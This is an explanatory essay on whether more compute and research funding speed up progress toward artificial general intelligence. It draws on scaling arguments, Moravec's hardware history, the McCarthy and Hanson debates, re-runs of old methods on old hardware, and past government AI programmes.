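# Does growth in compute and research funding predict faster progress toward artificial general intelligence?

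## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It has been a goal of AI research since the field began in the 1950s. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the name in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. For most of the field's history, people pursuing AGI had slow machines and small budgets. Since about 2012, companies have used investors' money to increase the computing power used for their largest models several-fold each year. The claim is that a lack of resources held back AGI research, and that the missing breakthroughs should follow now that those resources are available.

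The argument mixes two claims that need separate evidence. One is that more resources make AI systems more capable. The other is that growing resources make progress speed up. Every extra dollar could buy some capability while the yearly gain stays the same or shrinks.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. For most of its history, AGI research had very little computing power and very little money.
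2. That scarcity held progress back, more than any lack of ideas did.
3. Computing power and money are now growing fast.
4. So breakthroughs will come sooner than the past record suggests.

A past shortage of resources does not by itself show that the shortage held AI back, since a field can lack both money and a necessary idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his history of AI hardware, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in "The Bitter Lesson", both gave computing power a larger role than ideas in AI's progress. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that new resources go where the shortage was.

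Goertzel, who has led the annual AGI research conference since 2006, has complained about funding for many years. In 2010 he estimated that building CogPrime, his design for a thinking machine, would cost about $25 million, or roughly $5 million a year for five years, covering some 33 people, hardware and an office. He expected the project to produce an "AGI toddler" and thought the computers of the day were powerful enough. He had secured pay for only a handful of people, so nobody ever ran the experiment.

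Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports that Goertzel by then blamed inadequate computer infrastructure as well as a lack of funding. His complaint changed again after the money came. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, from spring 2026, he writes that the leading laboratories all bet on one architecture, scaled-up transformers (the neural-network design behind current language models). He expects transformers to be a component of AGI but doubts that they are its main architecture. Fast Company Middle East similarly describes massive compute going mostly to refining existing methods. Goertzel nonetheless thinks human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months of when he wrote, or could "easily" take 36 to 48.

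So he now argues that AI funding goes to the wrong research, where he once argued that there was too little of it. The new claim is harder to test, because a believer can blame any disappointing result from a well-funded project on the direction of the research. He was also recruiting investors in the same text.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference in Washington. The participants gave dates for four milestones, then said how those dates would change if $100 billion a year went into AGI research. Most did not expect the money to help much. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and many feared that sponsors would choose the wrong targets. Several thought massive funding would slow progress because scholars would turn to making money and to administration.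 One argued that AGI would grow out of successive generations of tools, which need time to mature even in a crash programme.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that extra funding would shift respondents' dates by only a few years. Their median guess was 2040 for even odds of an AI passing as human in conversation. (The funding was meant to be $100 billion, but a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms.) *How long until human-level AI?*, the journal version by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), adds that respondents had the greatest doubts about funding concentrated in a few approaches. Goertzel says funding has since been concentrated in roughly this way.

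The sample was only 21 people at a conference of enthusiasts, and AI Impacts suspects they were too optimistic about dates. But they would have received the money, so their doubts ran against their interest. The main weakness is that the question was about funding and did not separate salaries from chips.

### Compute, efficiency and capability

Present-day versions of the argument focus mainly on chips. *Compute* is computing power used for AI, measured in chips available or in operations performed. The unit for operations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The number 10^26, as in 10^26 FLOP, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Older work on computers often uses MIPS, million instructions per second, which measures a machine's speed and not the total work it has done. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten.

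Laboratories use compute in three ways. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train one model. *Experiment compute* goes to trial runs and research outside a released model's final training run. *Inference compute* is used to run the trained model, including when it reasons longer over a question or works as an agent through a chain of steps. A company that doubles its stock of chips may double its training compute, or it may serve more customers without training a larger model.

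Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text, and the *pretraining loss* measures its prediction error. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data and compute.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If an old method needs three times as much compute to match a new one, the new method's *compute-equivalent gain* is three. A model's *effective compute* is its training compute multiplied by all the efficiency gained since some reference date. It equals the compute that methods from that date would have needed to match the model's performance. *Research productivity* is the rate of improvement per unit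 of research effort.

Capability is harder to measure, because models soon answer nearly everything on a given test, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it. A *capability index* combines many tests into one score. The best-known index comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's statistical method places models and tests on the same scale, so two models can receive comparable scores without having taken the same tests. A *time horizon* is a more tangible measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, obtains it by timing human experts on tasks that take from a second to a working day. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warns against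 predicting a date for AGI directly from the trend in time horizons.

One problem with such dates is that people mean different things by AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, means a system that handles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Second Thoughts uses the term for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Some surveys of researchers require unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2009 participants disagreed on whether Nobel-quality science would come before or after passable conversation. Someone using Altman's wording could announce AGI years before someone waiting for machines to do every job.

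### The argument as people make it now

Altman gives the most compact version of the claim in *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 10 units to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. He adds that the economic value of intelligence rises far faster than intelligence itself, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. This is a reason to expect continued progress, but not faster progress unless spending multiplies by a larger factor each year than it did the year before.

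Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" on similar grounds. He estimated gains of about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithmic efficiency, plus further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and expected a second jump of that size by 2027. This forecast assumes that progress continues at its existing rate. He expected it to accelerate afterwards, when hundreds of millions of AGI systems would automate AI research and this surge in research labour would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

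Critics often argue against a stronger claim. In Fortune (2025), the "scaling hypothesis" is described as the belief that "merely throwing more computing power" into training will produce machine superintelligence. Altman's formula includes data as well as compute, and Aschenbrenner's sum includes better methods as well as compute, so refuting the claim about compute alone would not refute either of them.

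Forecasts of AGI by about 2030 tend to add that if it does not arrive by then, the wait may be long. Money, electricity and chip factories limit how long compute can keep multiplying, so AGI is most likely while compute is growing fastest. *Slowdown After 2028* considers the case where AGI has not arrived by the time growth slows. If training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, an amount of scaling that took about six years would take 20 to 25.

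### Level and rate: a worked example

Take a capability index that rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Let training compute grow 4x a year and efficiency 3x a year, which are round numbers of about the right size. The two multiply, so effective compute grows 12x a year, and the yearly gain on the index is

log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 3 = 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude.

If the laboratory's compute doubled once and then kept growing at the same rate as before, the doubling would add log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 orders of magnitude. At 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, that is 0.28 years of progress. Every later milestone would arrive about 3.3 months early, and the yearly gain afterwards would be unchanged. A one-off tenfold increase would move the dates by only about eleven months.

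Raising the growth rate of compute speeds up progress for as long as the higher rate lasts. If compute grows 8x a year instead of 4x, effective compute grows 24x a year, the yearly gain rises to 1.38 orders of magnitude, and progress is about 28% faster. A milestone that was ten years away would then be a little under eight years away. After five years, the faster path is about 17 months ahead, but it uses 32 times as much compute as the slower one.

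| Change | Growth of effective compute per year | Yearly gain, orders of magnitude | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12x | 1.08 | Steady progress |
| Compute doubles once | 12x after the doubling | 1.08 | Later dates move up by 3.3 months |
| Compute grows 8x a year | 24x | 1.38 | About 28% faster |
| Compute grows 48x a year | 144x | 2.16 | Twice as fast |
| Compute stops growing | 3x | 0.48 | About 56% slower |

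Exponential growth in resources therefore gives steady progress, and progress speeds up only if the growth rate rises. Fast growth in compute is a reason to expect faster progress only in comparison with a period when compute grew more slowly.

The shakiest assumption behind these numbers is that efficiency gains do not depend on compute. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If efficiency growth rose in step with compute growth, raising compute growth from 4x to 8x a year would also raise efficiency growth from 3x to about 5.2x a year, and progress would be 50% faster instead of 28%. The assumption also affects the estimate for a slowdown. If compute grew three to four times more slowly, as in *Slowdown After 2028*, progress in the example would continue at about 60% of its old pace, because efficiency would still improve 3x a year. If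 finding better methods takes more chips, progress would slow further.

The example also assumes that laboratories keep using the same share of their compute for training, that new ideas do not get harder to find, and that each point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has such constant units, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. For example, a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every year gains one hour in the first year and eight in the fourth. Progress appears to accelerate sharply on a chart of hours, but the same data form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating therefore has to specify the measure, and the claim is stronger when several measures agree.

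### What would count for and against

The claim can be tested first on periods when resources were scarce. If slow machines were the obstacle, methods that failed on old hardware should have worked on newer hardware with little change. If they worked only after someone invented something the early researchers lacked, scarcity was at most part of the explanation.

Sudden increases in funding allow a before-and-after comparison. If progress sped up some years after the money arrived and slowed once sponsors withdrew, that would support the argument. The comparison also has to establish whether the funding or the progress came first, because funders are drawn to fields that are already succeeding. Several of the 2009 participants already had a counterexample in mind, Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was well funded and followed a single paradigm but failed. On Goertzel's later view, that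 failure would show only that the paradigm was wrong.

One way to test the claim is to compare rival laboratories with unequal resources, since they work at the same time and can read the same papers. In a survey of AGI projects by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), the largest had over 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest. For a similar gap in training compute, the worked example implies that a laboratory with a hundredth of its rival's compute and equally good methods should trail by about 22 months. If poorer laboratories trail by much less, their methods are better or compute matters less than the formula implies. Good researchers also go to laboratories with more compute, which makes the effects of talent and compute hard to separate.

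The most direct evidence on speed comes from periods when progress changed pace without a matching change in compute. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the break in April 2024. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, which laboratories train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show strong evidence of a speed-up. In the worked example, compute would have to grow 48x a year to double the pace through compute growth alone. If compute actually grew at close to its old rate, something else caused the speed-up, although reasoning training may have worked only because pretraining had already made the models large enough.

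A further speed-up, inside Anthropic, makes it harder to separate the effects of compute from those of ideas. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors), METR judged in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the gain probably came from AI systems doing AI research. Those systems run on inference compute, so a laboratory in that position can use extra chips to run more AI researchers, and a test that looks only at training compute would miss this effect.

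## Was AI research before 2012 held back by slow computers?

Hans Moravec supplied the main evidence that slow computers held AI back. His 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the computer running a typical AI program stayed at about 1 million instructions per second.

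In the 1950s, a few AI centres used the largest computers of the day. As sponsors lost interest and the number of groups grew, each group had less to spend per machine. Groups bought progressively cheaper computers, which offset the improvement in hardware. The table follows Moravec's account and takes the 1970s price from his later recollections, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate price | Speed |
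|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | A million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, so improvements in hardware finally gave them faster ones. The computing power available to one AI program doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. A later version of Moravec's chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

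Moravec matches new abilities to these speeds. A vision program could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, using letter shapes that programmers had described by hand. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS.

The freeze concerns the speed of a single machine, but the total computing available to each researcher was growing. In the 1970s many users shared a PDP-10, and by the mid-1980s one person could have the same speed all day. Researchers could also let a program run for longer. Moravec cites a program called EQP, which in 1996 proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS machine with enough memory would have needed almost five years. Few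 laboratories would have committed a computer to one problem for that long, but in principle they could have found the proof.

### Chess, where companies lent the machines

Chess programs escaped the freeze because they made good publicity. From 1960 onwards IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess at some point, often with their best machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec values Deep Blue's speed at

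200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS.

That figure applies only to chess, but it is about 6,000 times what a typical AI program had a year later. Moravec credits the rise of computer chess to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences programs could explore.

Computer chess is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in Moravec's history, because it got fast machines while other branches of AI did not. It reached world-champion level. The weakness of the comparison is that companies did not choose chess at random. Chess has exact rules and a known method, searching through moves and replies, that works better on faster computers. The researcher Włodzisław Duch made this objection in a comment on Moravec's article, adding that Go was already much harder for such methods and everyday thinking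 harder still. Chess is good evidence that faster computers help once a field has a method that can use the speed.

### McCarthy's case that theory was missing

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and supervised Moravec's doctoral work, thought the computers of the 1970s were already good enough. Moravec remembers him joking that AI was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins.

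Their argument went back to *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), an essay Moravec wrote as a student. He estimated that the laboratory's computer was about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system. He thought this gap distorted research because people spent years looking for methods that would run on weak machines, with no evidence that such methods existed, when cruder methods might have worked on strong ones. He compared AI to flight. An underpowered aircraft is extremely hard to design, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can improve the wings afterwards.

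In his reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. He allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted, but denied that faster machines were strictly necessary or would be enough.

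McCarthy also proposed a test. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer could do everything the human visual system does to one large picture in 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours). A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force way to make a computer see, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

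A good test of whether slow computers were the obstacle is whether anyone had a program that could recognise a chair, even if it took two days, and nobody did. But this test leaves out the computing time needed to develop such a program. If each trial takes 44 hours, a researcher can run fewer than 200 a year, and a program that learns from examples has to process thousands of pictures before it can recognise anything.

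McCarthy held to his view for another three decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needed vastly more computation than a person, its designers did not understand the task. His example was Go, which he thought programs played badly because they could not divide the board into separate fights as people do. Within ten years, programs were beating the best human players by searching and by learning from games against themselves, both on a very large scale, and nobody had to hand-code a way to divide the board.

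In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec grants that a lack of concepts can seem a plausible obstacle to reasoning. But he calls the idea that it held back sensing "preposterous", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to swamp the computers of the time. Slow hardware does seem the more convincing explanation where a program had to process a great deal of data, but it is much less convincing for the logical reasoning that McCarthy cared about most.

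### Hanson's question: whose computer sets the pace?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether his history implied that the pace of AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one any researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest should speed up progress. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher before 1990 had much more than 1 MIPS. Hanson believed that some had used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with thousands of small processors.

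Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that most existing ones were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. A few AI laboratories got Connection Machines but hardly used them. He had spent part of a 1992 sabbatical trying half a dozen ways to run his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

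Moravec agreed that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have multiplied the recipients' computing power by 100. At one doubling a year, that equals about seven years of growth (log₂ 100 = 6.6). He added that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the 1% would still have ten times their old computing power, a lead of a little over three years.

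Moravec conceded that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He then worked out a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves each year. Closing that million-fold gap takes twenty halvings. Moravec held spending on computers constant and varied the number of people who shared it.

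| Researchers | Computing power per researcher | Year in which the hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1x | 20 |
| 500 | 2x | 19 |
| 125 | 8x | 17 |
| 10 | 100x | 14 |

Moravec did not believe the last row because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. He argued that discoveries depend partly on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model then lacked its most important part, an economic production function, which would give the number of successful trials for any number of researchers and amount of computing power. If adding researchers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

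Hanson had the stronger argument here. Moravec admitted that ten people with supercomputers would fail, so computing power could not have been the only thing limiting progress. Progress depended on both computers and the people running experiments with them, and a chart of MIPS can't show how much each contributed. Moravec was more convincing about the Connection Machine. Researchers gain little from processing power that ordinary programs can't use, so the fastest machine on paper is a poor measure of the computing power available to AI researchers.

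The exchange also gives little reason to expect money to transform the pace of progress. In Moravec's model, a hundredfold increase in computing power per person saves six years out of twenty, but the pace afterwards is the same as before, as with the one-off increases in the previous section's worked example. Another commenter asked why nobody should spend tens of millions of dollars on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec preferred to wait, replying that money buys "merely linear" increases while time brings exponential ones.

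Moravec never fully answered Hanson's other objection, about his choice of examples. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had all improved as computers got faster, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by processor speed. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning facts that someone had to enter into the program. Moravec said that such researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious thought. He may have been right, but faster computers would not have corrected that mistake.

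### New programs on old machines

Later experimenters could test this question directly by running modern methods at the speed of old computers. If a modern program does well at that speed, early researchers were held back more by their methods than by their computers.

In 2019 the researcher Michael Hippke tried this with Stockfish 8, a modern chess program. He limited how many positions it could search, to imitate slower computers, and measured its strength in Elo points, chess's rating scale. At 68 million instructions per second, the speed of a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994, it reached about 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary PC could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that the better algorithms were equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

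At lower speeds the advantage shrinks. Stockfish's rating fell to 2,470 at 17 MIPS and to 1,910 at 4.3 MIPS, and each halving of speed lowered the rating by more than the one before. At the 1 MIPS of Moravec's freeze, it would probably have lost to a decent club player. Better algorithms could have replaced a lot of hardware in the 1990s, but much less in the 1970s. Even the 1994 result slightly overstates what a PC of that age could do, since Hippke gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which almost no PC had then, although he found that memory made little difference.

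*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment, needed because a public rating list had tested old programs only on old computers. In 2020, Fichte and colleagues similarly compared SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They found that new solvers on old hardware beat old solvers on new hardware.

For neural networks, the best test is a re-run of early work by Yann LeCun. In 1989, he and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcode digits. It had 9,760 parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. They trained it on 7,291 small images using backpropagation, a method that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts the parameter to reduce that error. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

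The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he used similar ones. His copy misread 82 of about 2,000 test digits, against 102 for the original. He then kept the network and the data at nearly the same size but added methods researchers had developed since 1989, and the errors fell to 32. This took almost four times as much training, which would have taken about twelve days on the old Sun.

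When he instead kept the old methods and trained the network on seven times as many images, with more passes through them, it still made 54 errors. Judging by the number of images processed, that run would have taken about three months on the Sun. For this task, better methods would have helped far more in 1989 than extra computing power.

But someone had to find the methods first. At three days a run, a single workstation could complete about 120 runs in a year, while Karpathy's laptop does 120 in three hours. He also ran out of improvements. A miniature transformer did worse than LeCun's old design at this size, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer. Some modern ideas help only in large networks, so a researcher who thought of one in 1989 could have tested it and reasonably concluded that it was useless.

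### AlexNet

The strongest evidence for a hardware limit comes from 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network, later known as AlexNet, that won a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, and it learned by backpropagation. LeCun's 1989 network had used both ideas.

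AlexNet's scale was new. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs, while LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of digits. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), chips that manufacturers had designed for video games. If the work of training grows with the number of parameters times the number of pictures, one pass through the photographs took about a million times as much work as one pass through LeCun's digits. The 1989 workstation needed about three hours for each pass through the digits, so it would have needed some 350 years for one pass through the photographs. This estimate is rough, but the gap is too large for better programming to have closed it.

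AlexNet depended on better methods and a large labelled dataset as well as faster chips. It used a simpler artificial neuron, which in one test let a smaller network learn six times faster than the traditional kind. To keep the network from memorising too much of its training data, it also used altered copies of the pictures and dropout, which switches off half of some layers' neurons at random during training. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection labelled by hand by workers hired over the internet. No labelled collection on that scale had existed until shortly before, so a laboratory with AlexNet's graphics cards in 1995 would still have lacked the pictures to train it.

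Krizhevsky and his co-authors nonetheless expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". That expectation depended on having a design that could use both.

### The Bitter Lesson and the Hardware Lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) draws a general rule from histories like these. He argues that methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers on a project of a few years treat computing power as fixed, so they try to improve results by building in expert knowledge. This works until computers become far more powerful and a cruder method overtakes theirs. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation. Sutton gives similar examples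 from chess, Go and computer vision.

Sutton's argument supports only part of the claim that scarcity held AI back. He blames researchers at least as much as their computers, because they kept choosing methods that could not use more computing power when it became available. If researchers had had a thousand times the computing power in 1975, they might have used much of it on hand-written rules.

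The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks so that the program would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose each network's structure and label its training examples. Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including the engineers and the electricity. He has a point about convolution, which Sutton's essay mentions as something modern vision systems still build in. But convolution is one broad assumption about pictures, much less specific than the hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes that it replaced.

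*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) mainly criticizes the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which grew out of Sutton's essay, rather than the essay itself. It argues that scale is necessary but does not by itself explain recent progress. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Sutton's argument is historical and that both sides of the debate have relied mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Sutton's examples are also all successes. A fair count would include general methods that had plenty of computing power and still failed. Duch gave one such example in 1998, when he reminded Moravec that Japan's failed Fifth Generation project had boasted of its machines' logical inferences per second.

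The computer scientist Sara Hooker focuses on the kind of hardware researchers had rather than the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which need huge numbers of multiplications at the same time, while ordinary processors mostly carry out one instruction after another. Researchers had the key methods decades before they had suitable chips, and Hooker calls the years in between the "lost decades". The suitable chips eventually came from the games industry by a fluke. LeCun, who lived through those decades, also thinks that the available hardware and software greatly influenced the field, as he writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019).

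If Hooker is right, MIPS is the wrong measure, because bigger budgets in the 1980s would have bought AI laboratories faster machines that were still poorly suited to neural networks. Moravec's failure with the Connection Machine is a small example of the same problem, because its 4,096 processors suited some kinds of work but not his.

One objection is that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls its effect "double-edged", because chips that favour one approach draw researchers to something that works now, as graphics cards did after AlexNet. Another is that researchers can influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can design algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, and so help create a market for them. The hardest problem, which Hooker concedes, is that it is hard to model what would have happened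 with different hardware. Neural networks count as a delayed success only because they eventually succeeded, and ideas that never had suitable chips are missing from the record.

The available hardware still influences which AI designs succeed, and far more money is now involved. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that chipmakers are tailoring hardware to transformers, while efficient chips are lacking for other designs, such as diffusion models that write text by refining a whole passage step by step. This helps explain why money flows to one architecture, as Goertzel complains, because each new generation of chips makes the leading design cheaper to run and its rivals relatively more expensive to try.

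## What happened when governments spent heavily on AI?

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, governments in the United States, Japan and Britain paid for several large AI programmes, some with far more money than the $5 million a year that Goertzel later wanted for CogPrime.

| Programme | Years | Sum at the time | Average per year | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Mid-1950s to mid-1960s | $20 million | $2 million | Usable English versions of foreign scientific texts |
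| US Speech Understanding Research | 1971–76 | $15 million | $3 million | A computer that follows continuous speech |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | About $40 million | Parallel computers that reason by logic |
| US Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | $1 billion | $100 million | Machine intelligence for the armed forces |
| Britain's Alvey programme | 1983–88 | £350 million | £70 million | A competitive computing industry |

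None of the large government AI programs produced anything close to AGI. They failed for different reasons, and only some of those reasons support the idea that a lack of resources held AI back.

### DARPA's early money

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 to fund the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI took shape as a field. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, the scale of funding grew in 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened a computing office. At MIT, Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Tech could largely choose their own problems. They trained many of the field's first PhDs and wrote programs such as DENDRAL, which worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements.

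Speech recognition gives a clearer test. In 1971 DARPA's Lawrence Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that would understand 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a few speakers and a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems, and DARPA ended the programme after a dispute over the results.

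Two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had meanwhile tried a promising statistical method, but they waited some twenty years for hardware that could use it. Their program matched sounds to words and used the probability that one word would follow another. They took this work to IBM, where a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour to decode a single sentence. If the sentence took four seconds to say, the computer was 900 times too slow, and no one in the 1970s could have bought a machine that much faster than an IBM mainframe at any price. In late 1993 the Bakers judged that desktop computers would soon be fast enough, and in 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, began selling a 23,000-word dictation program.

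### ALPAC and machine translation

In 1964 the US government asked a committee of scientists, ALPAC, to judge the machine translation work it had been funding for a decade. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes a project at Georgetown University that after eight years still needed people to correct the computer's output. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translations. When physics readers used uncorrected machine translations, they worked 21% more slowly and their comprehension was 29% lower. A 1954 demonstration had looked better than the systems of ten years later only because its designers had picked simple sentences.

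The committee concluded that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". It also saw little need for machine translation, since the US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that the obstacle was a lack of basic knowledge about language. If researchers gained that knowledge, he expected improvements in computers to make machine translation cheap.

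ALPAC wanted the research to continue. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on studying language with computers, more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work. He argued that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appeared only with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. But ALPAC's report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*.

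Early machine translation programs followed rules written by linguists. Machine translation eventually became useful through programs that learned from huge collections of existing translations. This required both a new method and far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1966. More funding for the old method would probably have produced more rules.

### Lighthill and the AI winters

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. His report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives what he describes as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He was especially critical of robotics. He also blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider multiplies with every step it looks ahead. If each step offers ten choices, a computer 1,000 times faster can search only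 three steps further. By that argument, faster computers would help very little unless someone found a way to ignore most of the choices.

McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's report named many authors but cited no specific papers. The report was still influential. Britain cut its AI research sharply, and the National Research Council in the United States says the report contributed to DARPA's decision to move money from robotics to work with direct military uses.

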